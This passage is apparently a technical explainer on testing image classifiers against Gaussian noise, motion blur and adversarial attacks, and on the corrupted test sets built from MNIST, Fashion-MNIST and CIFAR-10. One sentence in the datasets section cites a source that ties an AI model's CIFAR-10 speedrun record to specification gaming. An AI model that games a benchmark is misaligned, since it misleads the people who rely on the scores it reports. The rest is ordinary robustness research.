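# Testing the robustness of image classifiers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, motion blur and adversarial attacks

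## The datasets and the two meanings of robustness

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are on a collection of labelled images. Researchers then run the classifier on a separate test set. Its clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly.

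A classifier with high accuracy on clean images may still make many errors when the images change slightly. In ordinary use, a sensor can add random noise in poor light, or the camera can move during the exposure and blur the picture. An attacker can also compute a change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a particular classifier err. Robustness means keeping the right label under both kinds of change. Papers on robust training often measure it on three small datasets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using Gaussian noise, motion blur and adversarial attacks. Tests with noise and blur usually give an average over random changes, while an attack searches for the worst change within a limit. A training method can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

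### Three small datasets

MNIST dates from 1998 and holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The digits come from a larger NIST collection. They are all centred and the same size, as *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks using Convolutional Auto-Encoders* (2023) notes, so a classifier faces little variation in scale or position. The task was already easy by 2017, when Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf proposed a harder replacement in *Fashion-MNIST* and cited accuracies above 99.7% on MNIST.

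Fashion-MNIST, their replacement for MNIST, has the same image size, split and file format, so a researcher only has to change the address from which a program downloads the data. The ten classes are kinds of clothing, shoes and bags from the online shop Zalando, with 7,000 products in each. Xiao and colleagues trimmed the shop's photographs, shrank the longest edge to 28 pixels by skipping rows and columns, sharpened and centred the images, inverted their brightness and converted them to grey. They left out white products because these hardly stood out from the pale background. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, scored 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 97.3% on MNIST with the same settings.

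CIFAR-10 (2009) contains 60,000 colour images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each 32 by 32 pixels. Its classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Because every pixel has a red, green and blue value, an image consists of 3,072 numbers, compared with 784 in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. This count, the dimension *d*, matters a good deal when comparing random noise with attacks.

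All three datasets are tiny by current standards, which is the main reason they are still used. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, achieved the result in the title on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. A standard run with ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, took about five minutes. The AI model Claude Fable 5 has since cut the time to 1.828 seconds, according to Fulcrum, in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. Speed is useful when the differences between methods are small. Jordan calculated that confirming an improvement of 0.02 percentage points takes about 133 training runs, or 11.1 hours of processor time with standard training and 7.3 minutes with the fast method. Saving time matters more for robust training, which is slower than ordinary training. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness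 of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, report that even the fast one-step form of adversarial training doubles the computation.

Researchers also use the small datasets for initial screening. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) tests its method on CIFAR images before moving to ImageNet-1K, a far larger collection of photographs. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) uses CIFAR-10 rather than CIFAR-100 because CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class instead of 100, which makes the estimates steadier. Because the split into training and test images is fixed, new scores can be compared with those from years ago, at least where the test settings also match.

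### Corruption robustness: an average

A corruption is a change that someone makes to an image without reference to the classifier under test. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as expected accuracy over a set of such changes:

$$\text{corruption robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\Big]$$

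Here *f* is the classifier, *x* an image with true label *y* from the data distribution *D*, and *c* a corruption from the set *C*. The formula measures how often the classifier still gives the right label after an image is corrupted, averaged over corruptions and images. In practice, researchers fix a list of corruptions and strengths, apply each to the test images and report the mean accuracy, called corruption accuracy. CIFAR-10-C, MNIST-C and Fashion-MNIST-C are ready-made test sets of this kind.

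Hendrycks and Dietterich intend the weights in *C* to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world. A benchmark that weights every corruption equally does not reflect these frequencies. Averaging can also hide a complete failure on one corruption. With fifteen equally weighted corruptions, getting every foggy image wrong lowers a classifier's average accuracy by at most 6.7 percentage points.

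### Adversarial robustness: a worst case

The worst case needs a limit, since an attacker with no limit could swap the picture of a cat for a picture of a truck. The threat model states that limit, together with what the attacker knows about the classifier. Usually it bounds the size of the perturbation δ, the list of amounts that the attacker adds to the pixel values, by a number ε (epsilon). Two measures of size, or norms, recur:

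$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which combines the changes to all pixel values. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the standard L-infinity limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets an attacker shift all 3,072 values by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. If every value shifts by the full amount, the L2 norm is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. Changing only one value from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1 on both measures, so an L2 limit of 1 allows that change but an L-infinity limit of 8/255 does not.

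A value of ε therefore means little without its norm. An L2 limit of 0.5 permits only modest changes to an image, but an L-infinity limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image uniform grey. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), which still uses Fashion-MNIST, reports results for the two norms separately.

Adversarial robustness is accuracy when each image receives the worst perturbation that the limit allows:

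$$\text{adversarial robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) = y\}\Big]$$

The subscript *p* stands for 2 or infinity, and *x* + δ must stay within the valid pixel range. The term in braces equals 1 when the classifier's label is right and 0 when it is wrong, so a single perturbation within the limit that causes a wrong label brings the minimum for that image to 0. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) describe the same idea geometrically as the probability that an image lies farther than ε from the nearest misclassified input.

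The minimum over perturbations has to go inside the average, so that each image gets its own perturbation. Hendrycks and Dietterich write it outside, so their formula, taken literally, applies one shared perturbation to every image, which is a weaker test. Suppose a test set has two images, and one perturbation causes an error only on the first and another only on the second. Either perturbation, applied to both images, leaves accuracy at 50%, while choosing one for each image reduces it to zero. Standard attacks choose a perturbation for each image. Shared perturbations are studied separately as universal adversarial perturbations, which *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes from regular ones.

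Nobody can try every allowed perturbation, and Ford and colleagues point out that computing adversarial robustness exactly is NP-hard for each test image. Researchers instead run an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters the image in small steps that raise the loss, or AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly afterwards. Because an attack may miss errors, robust accuracy is only an upper bound on adversarial robustness, and a weak attack makes a classifier seem more robust than it is. Corruption accuracy doesn't have this bias, because it is an average that a random sample estimates directly.

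### Random noise and blur are not attacks

Random Gaussian noise and motion blur in a random direction are corruptions, however badly they damage the image, because they are sampled from a distribution. Searching for the particular noise pattern or blur that makes a given classifier err would produce an adversarial perturbation instead.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) show in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* how much robustness to random perturbations can differ from robustness to adversarial attacks. They split CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST into two-class problems, trained a network on each and looked for the smallest perturbation that a gradient-based attack needed to change the label. For each image on which the attack succeeded, they then tested 2,000 random perturbations with L2 norms up to a stated multiple of the attack's. They counted an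 image as an error if any of the 2,000 changed its label.

| Median over two-class problems, test images | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | 89.96% | 53.01% |
| Of those, any of 2,000 random changes up to 2 times as large succeeds | 0.17% | 0.09% |
| Up to 5 times as large | 2.57% | 13.35% |
| Up to 10 times as large | 40.57% | 57.43% |

The experiments drew random changes from a ball around the image, not from a Gaussian distribution. They also used two-class problems, which are easier than the usual ten-class task, so the exact figures do not carry over to standard benchmarks. But the reason for the gap is general. Sutton and colleagues prove that near a flat decision boundary (the surface where the label switches), the chance that a random change of a given size crosses the boundary shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. This does not limit an attacker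 who can compute which direction leads across it.

Robustness to small attacks does not guarantee robustness to corruptions either, because corruptions are usually much larger. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ (sigma) of 0.1 has a typical L2 norm of 0.1 × √3072, about 5.5, on a CIFAR-10 image. A perturbation within the L-infinity limit of 8/255 has an L2 norm of at most 1.74, so the noisy image lies well outside the region the attack searches.

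Many papers nevertheless put the two kinds of test under one heading. Hendrycks and Dietterich observed in 2019 that "adversarial robustness" and "robustness" were often used interchangeably. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024), a paper on adversarial robustness, reports results for Gaussian, uniform and salt-and-pepper noise alongside two attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. This does no harm as long as each result is labeled with the test that produced it. In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) call random Gaussian noise "a basic white box attack", but white-box attacks use full knowledge of the classifier and random noise uses none.

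Their results show how such a table can mislead. For a ResNet-50 on MNIST, the lowest accuracies they list are 7.31% under the noise, 31.89% under PGD and 36.94% under FGSM, a one-step version of PGD. The worst change in a set can never leave accuracy higher than a random change from the same set, so either the noise was larger than the attacks were allowed to be, or the attacks were weak. There is reason to suspect weak attacks. The attacks' ε went up to 0.5, and if that is an L-infinity limit on pixels between 0 and 1, as is usual for these attacks, an attack can turn every digit into the same grey square. Worst-case accuracy then cannot exceed about 11%, the share of the most common digit, yet none of their three networks fell below 21% under PGD.

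In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) call both attacks and blur "modifications" but describe and score them separately. They injected random noise into an inner layer of a small Fashion-MNIST network. Unstructured noise raised accuracy under a strong gradient attack from 0% to 24%. Under motion blur of severity 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, accuracy was 29% with unstructured noise and 30% without it. The blur test used a weaker noise setting, so the two results are only loosely comparable, but a single pooled robustness score would have hidden the difference between them.

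### Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation

Adversarial training means training on perturbations found by attacking the model as it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10, state the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

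The inner part is the attack, which finds the perturbation in the allowed set *S* that makes the loss *L* largest for the current parameters θ. The outer part is the training, which chooses parameters that keep this worst loss small. In practice, the program runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images, then updates the parameters on the perturbed images instead of the originals. If the worst loss were small for every image, no perturbation in *S* could cause an error, but this guarantee does not cover changes outside *S*. The weak point is that the inner search may not reach the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that gradient-based attacks are unlikely to find perturbations with a much higher loss, but it does not rule out rare, isolated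 maxima.

Gaussian augmentation replaces the search with a random draw. The program adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value of a training image and then trains as usual:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\Big[L\big(\theta,\, \mathrm{clip}(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The clip function moves any value below 0 or above 1 to the nearest end of the range. The method needs no attack and adds almost no computation to training, but implementations vary. Rusak and colleagues add noise to half of each batch, to protect clean accuracy, and tune σ. Ford and colleagues add noise to every image and draw a new σ for each, uniformly between 0 and a chosen maximum. Some researchers combine the method with adversarial training, as *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025)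 does on CIFAR-10. The formulas for the two methods differ mainly in that adversarial training takes a maximum over perturbations, while noise augmentation takes an average. Kireev and colleagues explain that in high dimensions nearly all Gaussian noise has an L2 norm close to σ√*d*, so the augmented images lie near the surface of a sphere around the original. Training lowers the average loss on that surface but guarantees nothing about the points inside it, which include images with small adversarial perturbations.

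## How Gaussian noise and motion blur are added to an image

Gaussian augmentation adds noise to training images, and the Gaussian noise test adds it to test images in the same way. For the test, many researchers use the code that Hendrycks and Dietterich released with their benchmark, or a rewrite of it. The steps and settings below follow the version in YAMLE, a Python machine-learning library that adapts their code to several image sizes.

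### Gaussian noise

An image file usually stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. To add noise with standard deviation σ, the program:

1. divides every value by 255, so that black is 0 and white is 1;
2. draws a separate random number for each pixel and colour channel, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ;
3. adds each number to its pixel value;
4. clips the result to the range from 0 to 1;
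5. multiplies by 255 to return to the original scale.

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}(x + \sigma z,\; 0,\; 1), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

With σ = 0.1, a noise draw of +0.07 turns a mid-grey value of 128 into 146. The same draw leaves a white pixel at 255, because the result is clipped to that maximum.

### Motion blur

Motion blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels along a short line, as if the camera had moved during the exposure. The severity sets a radius *r* and a spread *s*, both in pixels. (The code calls the spread sigma, but it has nothing to do with the σ of the noise.) The program then:

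1. computes 2*r* + 1 weights from a bell curve, proportional to exp(−*i*²/2*s*²) at distance *i* from the centre, and scales them to sum to 1;
2. writes them in a line across a square grid of zeros, called the kernel;
3. rotates the grid by a random angle between −45 and 45 degrees;
4. convolves the image with the kernel, which means centring the grid on each pixel in turn, multiplying every weight by the pixel value under it and adding up the products;
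5. clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.

$$x'(p) = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\sum_q k(q)\, x(p+q),\; 0,\; 1\Big)$$

Here *p* is a pixel position and *k*(*q*) is the weight at offset *q* from the centre. All three colour channels use the same kernel. Clipping has almost no effect on blurred images, because an average of values between 0 and 1 also lies in that range.

The original code blurs images with ImageMagick, an image-processing program it calls through the Python package Wand. ImageMagick adds up weighted pixels at a list of whole-pixel offsets, while YAMLE rotates a grid of weights and interpolates, so the same settings give slightly different blurs. The angle also needs care because a 90-degree range covers only half of all possible directions. YAMLE writes the weights in a column of the grid, although the variable is named `horizontal_kernel`, so its blurs run mostly up and down.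 A version that starts from a row blurs mostly sideways.

### The settings for each severity

| Severity | Noise σ, CIFAR-10 | Noise σ, ImageNet | Blur (*r*, *s*), CIFAR-10 | Blur (*r*, *s*), ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 6, 1 | 10, 3 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 6, 1.5 | 15, 5 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 6, 2 | 15, 8 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 8, 2 | 15, 12 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 9, 2.5 | 20, 15 |

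YAMLE uses the CIFAR-10 columns for images up to 32 pixels wide and the ImageNet columns for images wider than 64. The same severity number means quite different strengths in the two sets. The harshest CIFAR-10 noise, at 0.10, falls between the two mildest ImageNet levels. The harshest blurs are closer relative to image width, with a spread of 2.5 pixels on a 32-pixel image (8%) and 15 pixels on a 224-pixel image (7%).

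On CIFAR-10, the spread rather than the radius determines nearly all of the blur. At severity 1, YAMLE's line is 13 pixels long, but 99% of the weight lies within two pixels of the centre. Severities 3 and 4 have the same spread and differ only in radius. The extra length carries about 0.1% of the weight, so the two are in effect the same test, and the five-level average counts that blur twice.

### How large the changes are

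The L2 norm of unclipped noise stays close to σ√*d* because its square is the sum of *d* squared draws, each averaging σ². At σ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the norm varies by only about 0.07 between noise samples, regardless of the image.

Blur has no such formula, because its size depends on the picture. A uniform grey image does not change at all, and halving an image's contrast halves the change. Kireev and colleagues measured the average L2 distance between clean and corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C:

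| Severity | Noise, σ√3072 | Noise, measured | Motion blur, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.22 | 2.19 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.26 | 3.51 |
| 3 | 4.43 | 4.31 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 4.99 | 4.83 | 4.32 |
| 5 | 5.54 | 5.34 | 4.97 |

The blur figures for severities 3 and 4 are almost equal, as expected from their settings. Every entry exceeds 1.74, the maximum for an attack with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. At σ = 0.1, about three quarters of the pixel values change by more than 8/255, and the largest change in an image is usually around 0.35, or 90 of the 255 brightness steps.

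On CIFAR-10, the measured noise is slightly smaller than the formula gives because of clipping, which removes about 7% of the squared L2 norm at severity 5. The loss is small because few values in a CIFAR-10 photograph are close to 0 or 1. On MNIST, clipping removes about half of the squared norm, because nearly all pixels are black or close to white. It cancels every negative draw on a black pixel and every positive draw on a white one. With σ = 0.3, the formula gives an L2 norm of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, which clipping reduces to 8.4/√2, or about 5.9.

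Clipping also biases the noise, which is then no longer independent of the image. Black pixels can only get brighter, by 0.4σ on average, and white pixels darken by the same amount. At σ = 0.3, the background rises to about 0.12 and the pen strokes fall to about 0.88.

### Fine detail and coarse detail

Two corruptions with similar L2 norms can still differ in which spatial frequencies they change. Any image is a sum of waves of brightness. Low frequencies are the long waves that make up broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies are the short waves that make up edges and texture. A Fourier transform computes the strength of each wave. In CIFAR-10 images, a wave's strength is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its frequency, according to *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021), so fine detail contributes very little.

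Gaussian noise adds the same expected energy at every frequency. Long waves in the image are strong enough to stay visible, while the short ones disappear under the grain. For this reason Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, class noise as a high-frequency corruption relative to natural images. They measure the share of a corruption's energy that lies in high frequencies:

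$$F = \frac{\|H(C(x) - x)\|^2}{\|C(x) - x\|^2}$$

*C*(*x*) is the corrupted image, and the filter *H* keeps only the highest frequencies, a 27 by 27 block of the 32 by 32 frequencies in a CIFAR-10 image. Unclipped noise spreads its energy evenly across all frequencies, so the filter keeps 27²/32², or 0.71, of that energy.

Motion blur only weakens waves already in the image. A spread of *s* pixels along the direction of motion multiplies the strength of a wave in that direction by about exp(−2π²*s*²*f*²), where *f* is the wave's frequency in cycles per pixel. At severity 1, a wave 10 pixels long keeps 82% of its strength and one 4 pixels long keeps 29%. At severity 5, these figures drop to 29% and less than 0.1%. Waves at right angles to the motion keep their full strength.

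Published measurements seem to disagree about which frequencies blur changes most. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) finds, on 5,000 ImageNet-C images at severity 1, that blur changes high frequencies more than fog or contrast does. *Robust Classification by Coupling Data Mollification with Label Smoothing* (2024) finds that on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the change due to blur decays exponentially as frequency rises, while the change due to noise is uniform across frequencies. Both findings can be true because blur removes the largest share of the highest frequencies, but photographs have so little energy there that the amount removed is small. Whether blur counts as a high-frequency corruption therefore depends on whether one compares it with the image, with noise or with fog.

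Gaussian noise adds 3,072 random numbers to a CIFAR-10 image, while motion blur uses only one random angle. The search for the most damaging blur at a given severity is therefore much smaller than the search for the most damaging noise.

### A pen stroke, a shirt and a photograph

Part of an MNIST digit might be a white stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 long on a black background. Noise with σ = 0.1 leaves the stroke at an average brightness of 0.96 and the background at 0.04, so the digit is still easy to see. The effect of motion blur depends on the stroke's direction relative to the blur. If YAMLE's severity-1 kernel is vertical, a vertical stroke changes only at its two ends, and the L2 norm of the change is 0.87. A horizontal stroke of the same size loses 36% of its brightness and gains a grey border above and below, which gives an L2 norm of 2.97. At severity 5, the horizontal stroke keeps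 only 31% of its brightness. A vertical blur can therefore erase the bar of a "7" while leaving a "1" legible.

Motion blur can permanently remove fine detail that would still be recoverable under Gaussian noise. Suppose a shirt has alternating light and dark stripes, each two pixels wide, that differ in brightness by 0.1. Noise with σ = 0.1 is as strong as this pattern, so a single pixel isn't enough to tell which stripe it belongs to. But averaging over 100 pixels of the same stripe reduces the noise to 0.01 and makes the stripes visible again. A classifier that pools information over a wide area can in principle do the same. A severity-5 blur along the stripes leaves them intact, but one across them reduces their contrast to less than 0.0001. This is far below the 1/255 between neighbouring brightness steps in an image file, so the stripes can't be recovered once the image is saved.

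In a CIFAR-10 photograph of an airplane, noise adds the same grain to the sky as to the fuselage, while blur barely changes the sky but smears the wing edges and tail. At severity 5, their average L2 norms over the test set are nearly the same, 5.34 for noise and 4.97 for blur. The difference is larger in LPIPS, a distance that compares how a trained network responds to two images. Kireev and colleagues measured 0.359 for noise and 0.211 for blur. How much the loss of fine detail matters depends on the dataset. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), removing high frequencies had little effect on accuracy on corrupted images for most tasks, but a larger effect for CIFAR-10 and TextileNet, a collection of fabric images.

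### What a paper has to report

A paper that says only that it added "Gaussian noise" has not described a test that anyone can repeat. Even "Gaussian noise of 0.1" on CIFAR-10 has several plausible readings:

| Meaning of 0.1 | σ on the 0-to-1 scale | L2 norm before clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, pixels from 0 to 1 | 0.32 | 17.5 |
| Standard deviation, pixels from 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 5.54 |
| Standard deviation, pixels from −1 to 1 | 0.05 | 2.77 |
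| Standard deviation, after dividing each channel by its own standard deviation (about 0.25) | 0.025 | 1.4 |
| Standard deviation, pixels from 0 to 255 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |

The largest norm is about 800 times the smallest. The fourth reading is an easy mistake to make, because many programs rescale images this way just before passing them to the network, and noise added after that step is a quarter of the intended strength. The description also needs to mention clipping, which reduces the norm from 8.4 to 5.9 on MNIST at σ = 0.3. Without clipping, the classifier receives pixel values that no real image contains.

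Yin and colleagues use pixel values from 0 to 1 and always clip them after augmentation. For each training image, they draw the standard deviation of the noise at random between 0 and a maximum. On CIFAR-10 the maximum is 0.1, so the average standard deviation is 0.05.

The way noisy images are stored can also change a result. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier, trained with Gaussian augmentation, on severity-5 noise. It scored 57% when they added the noise in memory and 10% on the released files, which Hendrycks and Dietterich had saved as lightly compressed JPEGs. A person can barely see the difference. The benchmark's documentation, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommends the released files so that everyone tests on identical images. For CIFAR-10, the official release, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), avoids JPEG compression by storing plain arrays of pixel values.

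A report of a motion blur test should state the radius, spread, range of angles and software, because a severity number alone is not enough, particularly on datasets for which the original code had no settings. For their Fashion-MNIST tests, Preble and colleagues padded the images to 32 by 32 pixels, converted them to whole numbers from 0 to 255, corrupted them and cropped them back to 28 by 28. They used the PyPI package *imagecorruptions*, which extends the original functions to greyscale images and other sizes and has its own version of motion blur. Severity 4 means a spread of 2 pixels in the CIFAR-10 settings and 12 in the ImageNet settings. On a garment 28 pixels long, a spread of 2 softens the edges, while a spread of 12 smears the garment across most of the frame. Their accuracy of about 30% at that severity is therefore hard to interpret without checking which settings the package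 applies.

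## The corrupted test sets: CIFAR-10-C, MNIST-C and Fashion-MNIST-C

With a ready-made test set, most of these choices are already made. Its makers choose the corruptions, settings and software, apply them to the test images once, and publish the resulting files for everyone to use. CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST each have such a set, named by adding "-C" for "corrupted". Despite their similar names, the sets differ in which corruptions they include and how they grade their strength. All three include motion blur, but only CIFAR-10-C includes Gaussian noise in its main list.

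### CIFAR-10-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich made CIFAR-10-C as a smaller companion to ImageNet-C, the main benchmark in their 2019 paper. They wanted a fixed list because researchers who choose their own corruptions can pick the ones that flatter their method. The list has 15 corruptions in four families:

- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
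- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression

Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor, and impulse noise turns scattered pixel values fully dark or fully bright, as bit errors can. Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 altered copies of the 10,000 test images, or 750,000 images. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images at the same severity, so the fog pattern, for example, differs from image to image.

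Hendrycks and Dietterich added four more corruptions, one per family, for validation: speckle noise (which is stronger on brighter pixels), Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Researchers can use these to tune a method, since tuning on the main 15 would make the final score too high.

The download does not separate the two groups. The CIFAR-10-C loader in the Python library pytorch-ood (*Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.cifar*) lists all 19 corruptions alphabetically, so a program that loops over the whole list averages 19 scores instead of 15. Even an average of 15 scores may not cover the standard 15 corruptions. Ford and colleagues report an overall CIFAR-10-C accuracy of 76.3% for an ordinary network, the mean of the 15 scores in their table. But those 15 include speckle noise and Gaussian blur from the validation group, and leave out Gaussian noise and frost. Leaving out Gaussian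 noise makes sense because they were also testing networks trained on it, but their overall figure is not comparable with a standard one.

### MNIST-C

MNIST had no standard corrupted version until Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, made one for researchers who still used the dataset to try out ideas quickly. They started from 31 corruptions in earlier work on robustness and image processing. For each one they chose a single strength that lowered accuracy but left the digit readable. They then trained convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, on various combinations of the 31 to see which corruptions caused similar failures, and kept 15 according to four criteria:

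1. Non-triviality: the corruption has to lower the accuracy of various models.
2. Semantic invariance: a person must still see the same digit. Mu and Gilmer checked this by looking at the images.
3. Realism: a model could plausibly meet the corruption in use, through the camera, the surroundings or a change to the object itself.
4. Breadth: the set should cover many kinds of change, without near-duplicates in appearance or in effect on the models.

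The 15 corruptions in MNIST-C are shot noise, impulse noise, glass blur, motion blur, brightness, fog, spatter, shear, scaling, rotation, translation, stripe, dotted line, zigzag and Canny edges. The first seven are modified versions of corruptions from ImageNet-C. Of the other eight, seven move or distort the digit or draw something over it, and Canny edges replaces it with the output of an edge-detection program. Mu and Gilmer count Canny edges as a physical modification, which is a very loose application of the realism criterion.

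Mu and Gilmer tuned the strength of each corruption to expose weaknesses in convolutional networks, so MNIST-C is hard for these networks by design. Other strengths might be hard for a different kind of classifier. MNIST-C also has only one strength per corruption, so it cannot show whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly as the corruption gets stronger.

Average accuracy on MNIST-C depends little on noise or motion blur. The plain convolutional network that Mu and Gilmer tested scored 93.67% on motion blur, 95.20% on impulse noise and 98.26% on shot noise, but only 56.33% on translated digits and 67.17% on Canny edges. Translation and Canny edges cause 55% of its errors on the 15 corruptions, while motion blur and the two kinds of noise cause 9%. Removing every noise and motion blur error would raise the average by less than one percentage point.

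Mu and Gilmer's published average for this network, 91.21%, is the mean of 16 scores, one for each of the 15 corruptions and one for the clean test set. Without the clean set, the average is 90.68%. Requesting "all" of MNIST-C in pytorch-ood gives the same mixture by default, because the list of subsets in *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.mnistc* contains an uncorrupted one called "identity". Including the clean images raises this network's average by only about half a point, but the increase is larger for a classifier that does badly on the corrupted images.

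### Fashion-MNIST-C

Fashion-MNIST-C came out of software testing. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) compared ways to sort a large pool of unlabelled images so that the ones a classifier gets wrong come first, which saves people from labelling thousands of easy ones. The comparison needed a pool with many misclassified images. The earlier study they were repeating had used adversarial examples, but Weiss and Tonella thought this unfair because many attacks stop as soon as the wrong label scores slightly higher than the others. The classifier's confidence is then low, so a sorting method that looks for uncertain outputs finds these images easily.

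Their results support the objection. In the earlier work, DeepGini, the method under study, scored above 98% on MNIST with adversarial examples. With corrupted images it scored 87.8%. Random sorting scores about 50%. Weiss and Tonella could use existing corrupted sets for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they knew of none for Fashion-MNIST, so they made their own.

Weiss and Tonella reused Mu and Gilmer's code. The dataset's documentation page, *Fashion-Mnist-C*, lists shot noise, impulse noise, glass blur, motion blur, shear, scaling, rotation, brightness, contrast, saturation and inversion. Mu and Gilmer had rejected the last three for the main MNIST-C. Weiss and Tonella also flipped and turned images, because most items in Fashion-MNIST face the same way (most shoes point left) and mirroring a shoe doesn't change its class. Flipping would not work for MNIST, because many mirrored digits are no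 longer digits.

For most corruptions they chose the severity at random for each image, so some changes are barely visible and others make the item very hard to recognise. This suits their purpose, since a realistic pool mixes easy and hard cases. Random severity is less useful for comparing training methods, because the score combines all severities and doesn't show at which severity a classifier begins to fail.

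### Gaussian noise in the three sets

| | CIFAR-10-C | MNIST-C | Fashion-MNIST-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | yes | not in the main set | not listed |
| Shot noise | yes | yes | yes |
| Impulse noise | yes | yes | yes |
| Motion blur | yes | yes | yes |
| Strengths per corruption | five | one | random for most |

MNIST-C does have a second part. The download page, *MNIST-C* (2019), offers a separate "leftovers" archive with the 16 corruptions that Mu and Gilmer did not select, but does not name them. In an appendix to their paper they announce 16 and describe only 15, none of them ordinary Gaussian noise. (The closest is "pessimal noise", which is Gaussian, but with a pattern of correlations between pixels that they trained to raise a network's loss.)

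The missing corruption is very probably Gaussian noise, because it is the only one of CIFAR-10-C's 19 corruptions (counting the validation group) that isn't named among Mu and Gilmer's 31. Anyone who needs it will have to look in the archive itself, because pytorch-ood's loader accepts only the names of the main subsets and its option for the leftovers is unfinished.

Gaussian noise scores on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST therefore do not come from the main published sets. Researchers usually add the noise themselves, with their own settings.

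Shot noise looks like a natural substitute, but on MNIST it is a much easier test. A simulation of shot noise draws a random count of light particles for each pixel and converts it back to a brightness:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\tfrac{1}{c}\,\mathrm{Poisson}(c\,x),\; 0,\; 1\Big)$$

Here *c* is the average count for a white pixel, and a lower *c* gives stronger noise. Before clipping, the result has mean *x* and standard deviation √(*x*/*c*). With *c* = 50, a mid-grey pixel gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, while a black pixel gets none. Most of an MNIST image is black background, which shot noise leaves unchanged but Gaussian noise fills with specks.

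The effect on accuracy is large. *LaF* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 MNIST classifiers and 30 CIFAR-10 classifiers from GitHub on both kinds of noise. At the highest severity, the worst MNIST classifier scored 83% on shot noise and 17% on Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, where few pixels are black, the worst classifier scored 32% and 25%. A high score on MNIST-C's shot noise is therefore poor evidence that a classifier can handle Gaussian noise.

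### Several tests called MNIST-C

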